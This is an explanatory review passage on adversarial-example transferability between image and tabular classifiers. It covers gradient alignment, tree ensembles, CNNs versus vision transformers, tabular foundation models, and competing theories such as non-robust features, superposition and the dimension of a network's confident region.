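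Charles and colleagues found an adversarial direction for certain two-layer ReLU networks that also fools linear classifiers, but an SVM's adversarial direction need not fool the networks. They tested this on MNIST with 50 neural networks and 50 linear SVMs, each trained on 10,000 random digits. The attack took 40 gradient steps, with L-infinity budgets from 0.01 to 0.40, and they compared it to random noise within the same budgets. Examples made against one model often fooled others of the same class. Examples made against networks also fooled SVMs much more often than noise did, but examples made against SVMs fooled networks only slightly more often than noise did.

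The noise baseline makes this experiment more informative than the earlier comparison of five classifiers. SVM attacks caused few errors in networks, and the baseline shows that almost all of those errors could be the effect of any change of that size. Without the baseline, they would have looked like weak transfer.

### Gradient alignment

Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, explain transfer by comparing the gradients of the two models' losses. An L2 attack of size ε moves the input along the source's gradient. If the target is roughly linear nearby, the attack raises the target's loss by about

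ε × (length of the target's gradient) × cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attack made directly on the target would have a cosine of 1, so the cosine shows how much of the possible damage transfers.

Suppose the source's gradient is (3, 4) and the target's is (4, 3). Both have length 5, and their cosine is (3×4 + 4×3)/(5×5) = 0.96. The transferred attack raises the target's loss by 4.8ε, compared with 5ε for a direct attack. If the target's gradient is (4, −3) instead, the cosine is zero and the transferred attack has almost no effect.

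In high dimensions, even a small cosine between the source's gradient and the target's can matter. A random direction in a 784-pixel image typically has a cosine of about 1/√784, or 0.036, with the target's gradient. A source with a cosine of 0.2 transfers only a fifth of the damage, but that is still more than five times what random noise causes.

Demontis and colleagues tested whether gradient alignment explains transfer, using handwritten 8s and 9s and a range of models: linear and Gaussian SVMs, two other linear classifiers, fully connected networks and random forests. The source and target models were trained on separate sets of 5,900 digits. When the two models' gradients were better aligned, their adversarial perturbations were more similar, and the transferred attack came closer to doing as much damage as a direct attack on the target.

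Strongly regularized targets have smaller gradients and were harder to fool than weakly regularized targets of the same kind. Strongly regularized sources also made better attacks, because their loss is smoother and changes less from one training sample to another. A less stable source can lead the attack to a point that fools only that source. The strongly regularized Gaussian SVM, with a length scale of about 7.1, was among the better sources, along with the regularized linear models. Gradient attacks also worked well at that length scale in Han and Rubinstein's tests. Training the sources on only a fifth of their data barely weakened the attacks.

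Demontis and colleagues compare strongly and weakly regularized models of the same kind, and they warn against comparing complexity across learning methods. Their result is therefore compatible with that of Charles and colleagues, who found that the simpler class was the worse source. A smooth neural network can be a better source than a less smooth one even if linear SVMs are poor sources of attacks on neural networks.

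### Why forests fail

Random forests have no useful gradient, so gradient alignment cannot explain why attacks transfer to them. On the digits, the forests misclassified examples made against most other models, even at small perturbation budgets. Demontis and colleagues found a tree that predicted "8" if one pixel was above 0.002 and "9" otherwise. The attack had raised this pixel from 0 to 0.028. An L2 attack changes nearly every pixel slightly, so it is likely to push some pixel across a threshold on the path through each tree.

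Random noise would also cross that threshold about half the time. Trees may therefore fail on transferred examples because they are sensitive to almost any widespread change. This sensitivity could partly explain the 87.42% error rate that Papernot and colleagues measured for a decision tree, and a random-noise baseline would show whether it does.

Forests were much more robust on DREBIN, a collection of Android apps described by yes-or-no features such as the permissions they request. The attacker could add up to 30 features to a malicious app but not remove any, and such a small number of changes is unlikely to affect every tree. The direction of the attack still came from other models, so how well it transferred to forests depended largely on how many features it changed.

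### Convolutional networks and transformers

Mahmood and colleagues measured transfer between vision transformers, ordinary ResNets and Big Transfer (BiT) models. They used only images that both models classified correctly and reported the best of three attacks for each pair. These are some of the results on CIFAR-10 at an L-infinity budget of 0.031:

| Source | Target: transformer ViT-L/16 | Target: BiT-50x1 | Target: ResNet-56 |
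|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer ViT-B/16 | 88.9% | 43.4% | 13.9% |
| BiT-101x3 | 13.7% | 75.9% | 7.8% |
| ResNet-164 | 5.0% | 22.3% | 83.6% |

Adversarial examples transferred well within each model family but mostly poorly between families. The difference between convolution and attention cannot fully explain this, because BiT models and ResNets are both convolutional, yet only 7.8% of the examples made on BiT-101x3 fooled ResNet-56. The transformer's examples fooled BiT-50x1 much more often than ResNet-56, possibly because the transformers and BiT models were both pretrained on large datasets. Differences in training can therefore limit transfer as much as differences in architecture.

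Two models can share adversarial examples even when attacks transfer poorly between them. Mahmood and colleagues combined the gradients of a transformer and a BiT model in one attack, giving extra weight to the pixels that the transformer attended to most. They tested it on a defence that picks one of the two models at random for each image. The attack succeeded 74.0% of the time on CIFAR-10 and 91.8% on ImageNet. An attack that never fooled both models on the same image could succeed at most 50% of the time, so at least 48% of the CIFAR-10 examples and 84% of the ImageNet examples must have fooled both.

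These examples do not prove that the two models share a weakness either, because one image can contain two separate changes that each fool a different model, as with the artificial 3s and 7s.

### What later attacks changed

Later attacks transferred better. In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization*, Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) attribute weak transfer from transformers to overfitting, meaning that the attack exploits peculiarities of the source model. Their attack strengthens the parts of a perturbation that depend on information common to several models and suppresses the rest. Gu and colleagues describe an older remedy, which resizes and pads the image at random during the attack so that the perturbation has to work on many versions of it. This makes the attack slightly weaker on the source model but better at fooling other models.

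*Beyond Deceptive Flatness* (2025) reports that adversarial examples made on the transformer ViT-B/16 with one recent method fooled four convolutional networks 71% to 80% of the time. Attacks from the convolutional network Inception-v3 on the transformer were much less successful. In *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a basic attack made on four convolutional networks at once fooled each of them on over 99% of images. It succeeded on 65.3% of images for Swin, a transformer with local attention, and on only 32.2% for a plain vision transformer. The difference may be because Swin processes images more like a convolutional network does.

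The low transfer rates in early studies were therefore partly due to weak attacks. A transfer rate is only a lower bound on how many adversarial examples two models share, just as a failed attack does not prove robustness. The persistent gap between the plain transformer and Swin still suggests that architecture matters.

Adversarial training can sharply reduce transfer. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) found that one of the strongest transfer attacks succeeded 87.39% of the time on an undefended ImageNet model but only 2.17% on an adversarially trained one. Their survey of ten theories of transfer found that most of the supporting experiments had used large budgets or undefended targets. Gradient alignment, for example, may explain transfer between ordinary models better than transfer to robust ones.

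Adversarially trained models can also be better sources for transfer attacks. In the same study, using them raised the success rate against robust targets by an average of 6.49 percentage points. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that attacks generated on them were stronger than those generated on ordinary models, in both directions between convolutional networks and transformers. Adversarially training the source model can thus increase transfer between architectures that otherwise share few adversarial examples.

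### Foundation models for tables

*On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models* (Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues, 2025) tested the transfer of attacks on tabular data. TabPFNv2 and TabICL are transformers pretrained on synthetic tables. They classify a new record by reading it alongside a set of labelled records, up to 10,000 in this study, without updating their weights. An attacker can therefore use one as a substitute for another model with a modest amount of data and no further training.

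The attack altered records, while keeping them valid, to make models miss positive cases such as phishing websites. The table shows the percentage of positive cases that a random forest and XGBoost still recognized.

| Source of the altered records | Credit: forest | Credit: XGBoost | Phishing: forest | Phishing: XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 64.6 | 67.9 | 95.9 | 97.4 |
| TabPFNv2 | 30.8 | 32.7 | 82.2 | 53.1 |
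| TabICL | 34.8 | 36.8 | 86.5 | 61.3 |
| VIME, a neural network | 6.5 | 10.2 | 80.5 | 72.9 |
| Random forest | 27.5 | 42.1 | 48.3 | 63.0 |
| XGBoost | 39.2 | 10.3 | 78.8 | 16.3 |

Attacks on the foundation models transferred to both tree ensembles. On the credit data, they damaged XGBoost more than attacks on the random forest did. VIME was the most effective source on the credit data, but on the phishing data TabPFNv2's examples damaged XGBoost more than VIME's did.

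On the credit data, the forest recognized 6.5% of cases when attacked with VIME's examples, compared with 27.5% when attacked directly. The direct attack could not use gradients, so it relied on a search, which must have missed many adversarial examples. Transfer is therefore a useful check on the robustness of models without gradients.

Some pairs of models showed no transfer. On the phishing data, VIME recognized 92.5% of positive cases without an attack and 93.8% of those altered to fool TabPFNv2. The study compares every result with clean data but not with random valid changes. It also attacks only positive cases, so a model that tends to classify any unusual record as negative would look vulnerable to transfer.

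### Shared data or similar models

When a directed perturbation fools two models much more often than noise does, the models are probably sensitive to some of the same directions. Both could have learned these directions from the data, as the attack based on class averages shows. Non-robust features are one possible example. The shared sensitivity could also come from similarities between the models themselves. Logistic regression and a linear SVM have the same functional form, and many neural networks are nearly linear around an image. Most of these experiments trained the models on the same dataset, so a high transfer rate cannot separate the two explanations.

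A low transfer rate is just as hard to interpret, because an attack follows only one of many adversarial directions and can miss the ones the models share. The convolutional networks that Tramèr and colleagues tested shared only about 2 of 15 directions, and an attack along one of the others will not transfer.

On CIFAR-10, 42.5% of adversarial examples made against ViT-L/16 fooled BiT-50x1, but only 5.7% of those made against BiT-50x1 fooled ViT-L/16. Gradient alignment at the original image cannot explain this asymmetry, because the cosine between two gradients is the same whichever model is the source. The models must differ in how far their decision boundaries are from the image, how strongly their losses respond to perturbations, or how their gradients change along the attack's path. These properties depend on the model and its training as well as on the data.

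## Experiments that vary the data or the model separately

Rankings and transfer rates rarely separate causes in the data from causes in the model. A more direct test is to change one suspected cause and hold the rest fixed. The comparison of splitting rules for tree ensembles did this by changing only the model. The best-known experiments keep the model the same and change the data.

### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

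*Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines a feature as any function that turns an input into a number. With labels of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if the label times the feature is positive on average. It is robustly useful if this average stays positive after the worst change to each input within the budget. A non-robust feature is useful but not robustly useful.

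Suppose one feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. A second feature averages +0.1 and −0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The first feature alone classifies 84% of inputs correctly, and the second alone classifies 98%. The most accurate linear classifier gives the second feature 40 times the weight of the first. An L-infinity change of 0.2 lowers the first feature's average from 1 to 0.8 but changes the second's from 0.1 to −0.1, so the more useful feature now indicates the wrong class.

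### Training on images that look mislabelled

To find out whether real images contain such features, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set in which almost nothing else could help:

1. They trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10.
2. For each training image, they picked a target class, either at random or by a fixed rule, the next class in the list. Under the rule, every cat gets the target "deer".
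3. They used PGD to push the image towards the target class, with an L2 budget of 0.5.
4. They labelled the altered image with the target class and trained a new network on these images alone.

An altered image of a cat still looks like a cat to a person, but it is now labelled "deer". The table gives the new network's accuracy on ordinary, correctly labelled test images.

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
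|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class as target | 43.7% | 64.4% |

The last row is the most informative. A network that learned from the visible objects would label cats as deer and get almost every test image wrong. On CIFAR-10, the new network gave 43.7% of test images their correct label and only 16.2% the next class in the list. It must have learned mainly from the perturbations, and what it learned also applied to unaltered images. When Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network instead, the result reversed, with 5.8% of test images labeled correctly and 65.5% labeled as the next class.

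The random-target result needs more caution because a perturbation can also slightly strengthen a robust feature of the target class, such as a blue background for aeroplanes. With random targets, the visible content of the images is unrelated to their labels, so it does not counteract this faint signal. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, trained a linear classifier on ten provably robust features of these images, which reached 23.5% on the CIFAR-10 test set, where guessing gives 10%. With the fixed rule, it reached only 6.8%, so this kind of leakage does not explain the 43.7%.

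Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, objected that a network can learn from wrong labels without any perturbation. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images it misclassified, labeled with its wrong answers. A new network trained on these unaltered images reached 49.7% test accuracy. On this view, the labels transfer what the first network learned. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, accept this but say it restates their own hypothesis, since a network can only pass on features that work on new images. For example, a network that labels a horse on grass "frog" may be relying on a real link between green backgrounds and frogs. Wallace's experiment still shows that learning from wrong labels is not in itself evidence of non-robust features. In the fixed-rule experiment,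 that evidence comes from the small size of the perturbations and the misleading visible objects.

### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built adversarial examples that carry no lesson for another network. The attack pushes one ResNet-18 towards the target class and, at the same time, keeps ten others on the correct class. It minimizes

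L(f, x, target) + average of L(fᵢ, x, correct class)

where f is the network under attack and the fᵢ are the other ten. The attack succeeded on over 98% of images. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of adversarial example, at an L-infinity budget of 8/255 and an L2 budget of 2.5.

| Attack | Transfer to a new network | Test accuracy after training on the examples | Accuracy if the next class counts as correct |
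|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, L-infinity | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's, L-infinity | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, L2 | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's, L2 | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A network can therefore have weaknesses unique to it, which Nakkiran calls bugs. The attack pushes ten networks towards the original class, so it may also strengthen patterns of that class, which could explain part of the high figures in the last column. The PGD rows show that the original effect depends on the settings. Under the L-infinity attack, the new network learned more from the visible objects than from the perturbations.

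Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from useful features. They also see the result as support for their view, because networks learned nothing from the examples that failed to transfer. Ilyas and colleagues had found the same link across architectures. They trained five kinds of deep network on the fixed-rule images made with a ResNet-50. The better an architecture learned from these images, the more often the ResNet-50's adversarial examples fooled a normally trained network of that architecture. Engstrom and colleagues report that Nakkiran's examples fall on the same trend line. We would expect this trend if transfer comes from shared features, but five similar architectures are a narrow sample of model classes.

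Nakkiran also constructed a dataset with no fragile pattern to learn. Each image is all black or all white, apart from a little pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. With black as −1 and white as +1, a linear classifier can withstand any L-infinity change of up to 0.9. For a ResNet-18 that fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training labels, an adversarial change of 0.01 changed the prediction on almost every test image. The network was still robust after one pass through the data, so the vulnerability came from fitting the wrong labels. Wrong labels similarly harm a nearest-neighbour classifier with k = 1.

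*Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) measures how common the two kinds are. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues trained four more networks of the same design from different random starts and recorded how much an adversarial change moved the four networks' average prediction. Under weak attacks, a sizeable share of successful examples barely moved the average, so they count as bugs. Under stronger attacks, most examples moved it substantially. In a separate test, random flips, crops and colour changes restored the original label for 86% of examples built not to transfer, but for fewer than 5% of ordinary PGD examples.

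However, the method cannot separate the effects of the data from those of the architecture. If all ResNet-50s had the same weakness because of their design, all five networks would fail together, and the method would count the weakness as a feature of the data. Shift invariance could produce such a weakness.

### Removing fragile features from the data

If non-robust features cause vulnerability, removing them from the training images should make an ordinarily trained network robust. Ilyas and colleagues approximated this with an adversarially trained network. For each training image, they started from a different, randomly chosen image and altered it until the robust network's last hidden layer responded as it did to the original. The new image then contains the patterns that the robust network uses, while any others come from the random starting image and say nothing about the label. As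 a control, they did the same with an ordinary network. These are the results on CIFAR-10 under L2 attacks:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Budget 0.25 | Budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to the robust network | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
| Ordinary, on images matched to the ordinary network | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

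The networks in the last two rows were trained the same way, so the difference in robustness comes from the images. Engstrom and colleagues conclude that no part of ordinary training, such as the ResNet architecture or the optimizer, makes a network fragile on every dataset.

But a large gap to adversarial training remains, and it is wider at standard budgets. At an L-infinity budget of 8/255, Crawford and colleagues measured robust accuracy of 61.6% for adversarial training and 2.0% for ordinary training on the matched images. They argue that these images still contain non-robust features. Part of the vulnerability may instead come from the model and its training, in which case new images would not remove that part.

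In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) favour the second reading. They trained networks on both kinds of matched image with four methods, one that uses labels and three that don't. Of the three without labels, contrastive learning trains a network to recognise two altered copies of the same image, masked modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion modelling trains it to remove noise. They then fitted a linear classifier to each network's learned features, tested it on ordinary images, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method achieved after training on ordinary images.

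On Tiny ImageNet, images matched to a robust network gave 0.88 with ordinary training and 0.78 with contrastive learning, while images matched to an ordinary network gave 0.65 and 0.07. Adversarial examples transferred well between three architectures trained with labels, but poorly between networks trained by different methods, even when both were ResNets. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to a training method.

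This is good evidence that the training method influences which patterns a network uses, but weaker evidence that the patterns are not real. In the images matched to an ordinary network, the visible object has nothing to do with the label, and a method that never sees labels is unlikely to pick out the faint pattern that predicts them. A pattern can predict the label in the data even if some methods fail to find it. Li and colleagues also did not repeat the experiment with relabelled adversarial examples, which is the stronger evidence for non-robust features.

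Their results on robustness are harder to explain by the data alone. When they made the matched images with a network robust to L-infinity changes, accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 was 3.5% after ordinary training and 0.2% after contrastive learning.

### More features than neurons

A different account attributes adversarial vulnerability to how the network represents features, which it defines as directions in the activity of a hidden layer. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 mutually perpendicular directions, but it can represent 100 features if the directions overlap, which is called superposition. This works well when only a few features are active at once, because the overlapping features then rarely interfere with each other. An attacker can choose an input that makes the overlaps all interfere at once.

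Suppose a layer represents 100 features as random directions in 20 dimensions. Two directions then typically overlap by 1/√20, or about 0.22. Changing one feature by 0.1 moves the layer's reading of it by 0.1. Spreading an L2 change of 0.1 over the other 99 features, in the proportions that affect this reading most, moves it by 0.1 × √(99/20), or about 0.22. The feature itself has not changed, but the small effects of the other 99 add up, as they do in a linear classifier.

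Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested whether superposition makes models vulnerable, using small models that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then reconstruct them. They trained 30 models on data in which each feature was active between 10% and 100% of the time. When features were rarer, the models represented more of them, and an attack that changed the input by 10% of its L2 norm did more damage. Vulnerability dipped where the models represented pairs of features in opposite directions, so the arrangement of features matters as well as their number. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

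Gorton and Lewis increased superposition by making the data sparser, so the data and the hidden layer changed together. They argue that sparser data should, if anything, make the models look more robust. Varying the number of hidden units on fixed data would better isolate the model's effect. The models also reconstruct their inputs rather than classify them.

No one can yet set or directly measure the amount of superposition in a real network. Gorton and Lewis took four ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet with L2 budgets of 0, 1, 3 and 5, and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rebuild a layer's activity from a few entries in a long list of learned features. The autoencoders made smaller errors on the more robust networks, which Gorton and Lewis read as a sign of less superposition. In the last group of layers, PGD raised the average number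 of active features from 126 to 351. Both results fit the superposition account, but adversarial training changes much else in a network. For example, it may make a layer's activity vary along fewer directions, which alone would make the activity easier to rebuild.

Superposition cannot explain why linear models and trees are vulnerable. A linear classifier has no hidden layer to pack features into, and with 784 pixels and ten classes, it needs only ten directions in a 784-dimensional space. A tree compares single pixels with thresholds, so it has no overlapping directions either. Both are still easy to fool, and the linear case shows that fragile features do not require a hidden layer. *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019) studied linear features of real images, and Engstrom and colleagues regard the results as further evidence that useful non-robust features exist.

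Gorton and Lewis make their claim only for neural networks, where superposition could still be an important cause of vulnerability. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), which covers small models and vision transformers, concludes that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable but has not been shown to be necessary. It also reports that correlations and sparsity in the data determine how features overlap. If so, two networks trained on the same data could end up with similar overlaps, and attacks would transfer between them. Superposition would then result from both the data and the network's limited size.

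### The size of a class in image space

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, look at every image that a network confidently assigns to a class, including images that mean nothing to a person. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold for the class. To sample it, they start from random noise and follow the gradient until the network gives the class a probability above 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio:

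(sum of the variances)² / (sum of the squared variances)

The variances are those along the samples' principal directions. Two equal variances give 2, while variances of 1 and 0.1 give 1.2.

The ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072 for an ordinary WideResNet on CIFAR-10. It was about 10 for the real photographs in a class, and a second method of estimating dimension gave about 20. An ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet had a ratio above 130,000 out of a possible 150,528, compared with about 20 for photographs. Salvatore and colleagues argue that a region spread through almost all of image space must pass close to every image, so a small change is enough to enter it.

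Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the ratio fell as robust accuracy rose, to about 250 for the most robust networks. The regions in these networks were also further from random starting images. Samples usually looked like noise, but in the most robust networks, a few classes with ratios of roughly 80 to 300 produced recognisable dogs, deer and horses.

These are correlations. No one lowered the dimension directly to see whether robustness improved, and adversarial training could change both dimension and robustness. The measurement itself also produces part of the correlation. Random noise varies almost equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change is enough to make a fragile network confident, the samples are still almost the original noise, so their ratio must be close to 3,072. A high ratio may therefore be a consequence of fragility.

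The ratio measures how evenly the samples spread, not the dimension of the region in the strict sense. A network's output changes continuously with the image, so around any image above the 90% threshold there is a small ball of images that are also above it. The region therefore has all 3,072 dimensions for every network, robust or not.

To connect dimension with distance, Salvatore and colleagues replace the region with an ellipsoid of d dimensions, placed at random in a space of D dimensions. The average squared distance from a random image to it is approximately

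(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²

where R is the root mean square of the ellipsoid's radii. The first term is the distance in the directions the ellipsoid does not cover. With D = 3,072, it falls from 510 at 10 dimensions to 2 at 3,060. The second term is the distance that remains in the directions it does cover. With the radii they chose, the squared distance falls from about 500 to about 50.

The derivation proves that a randomly placed ellipsoid tends to be closer if it has more dimensions and its radii stay the same, but not that a network's regions resemble ellipsoids or that real images lie at random relative to them. Even a squared distance of 50 is an L2 distance of about 7, four times the largest L2 change that an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows, so the model explains a trend but not adversarial examples at the usual budgets.

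Nakkiran's black and white images show why the position of the real data matters. A linear classifier that uses only average brightness, with steep enough scores, would classify random noise as white with 90% confidence after a very slight brightening, and its samples would have almost full dimension. But a real black image would have to change by half the pixel range to be classified as white. On CIFAR-10, Salvatore and colleagues measured distances from real images for one class, trucks, and found that they closely followed the distances from noise.

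### What each account predicts for other model classes

The accounts overlap, so adversarial examples in one more neural network would not help to choose between them. Other model classes offer sharper tests.

| Account | Observation that would favour it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Non-robust features in the data | Relabelled adversarial images also teach kernel machines and trees to classify clean images | Shown for deep networks only |
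| Bugs of individual models | Models of the same class, trained on the same data, fail on different changes | Shown for ResNets, with attacks designed to find such changes |
| Superposition | Wider hidden layers are more robust on the same data, and models without hidden layers escape | Wider layers not tested separately; linear models and trees are vulnerable |
| Dimension of the confident region | The ratio predicts robustness across model classes, and lowering it directly improves robustness | A correlation among neural networks |

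The closest evidence for non-robust features outside trained networks comes from Tsilivis and Kempe, who found fragile features in neural tangent kernels, and from Tramèr and colleagues, who based an attack on class averages.

The relabelling experiment would be easy to repeat with other model classes, and the results could differ. A nearest-neighbour classifier would probably learn the shifted labels and classify cats as deer, because an L2 change of 0.5 rarely alters which CIFAR-10 images are closest to each other. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the data may contain useful non-robust features that only certain architectures can learn, and such a result would be consistent with that.
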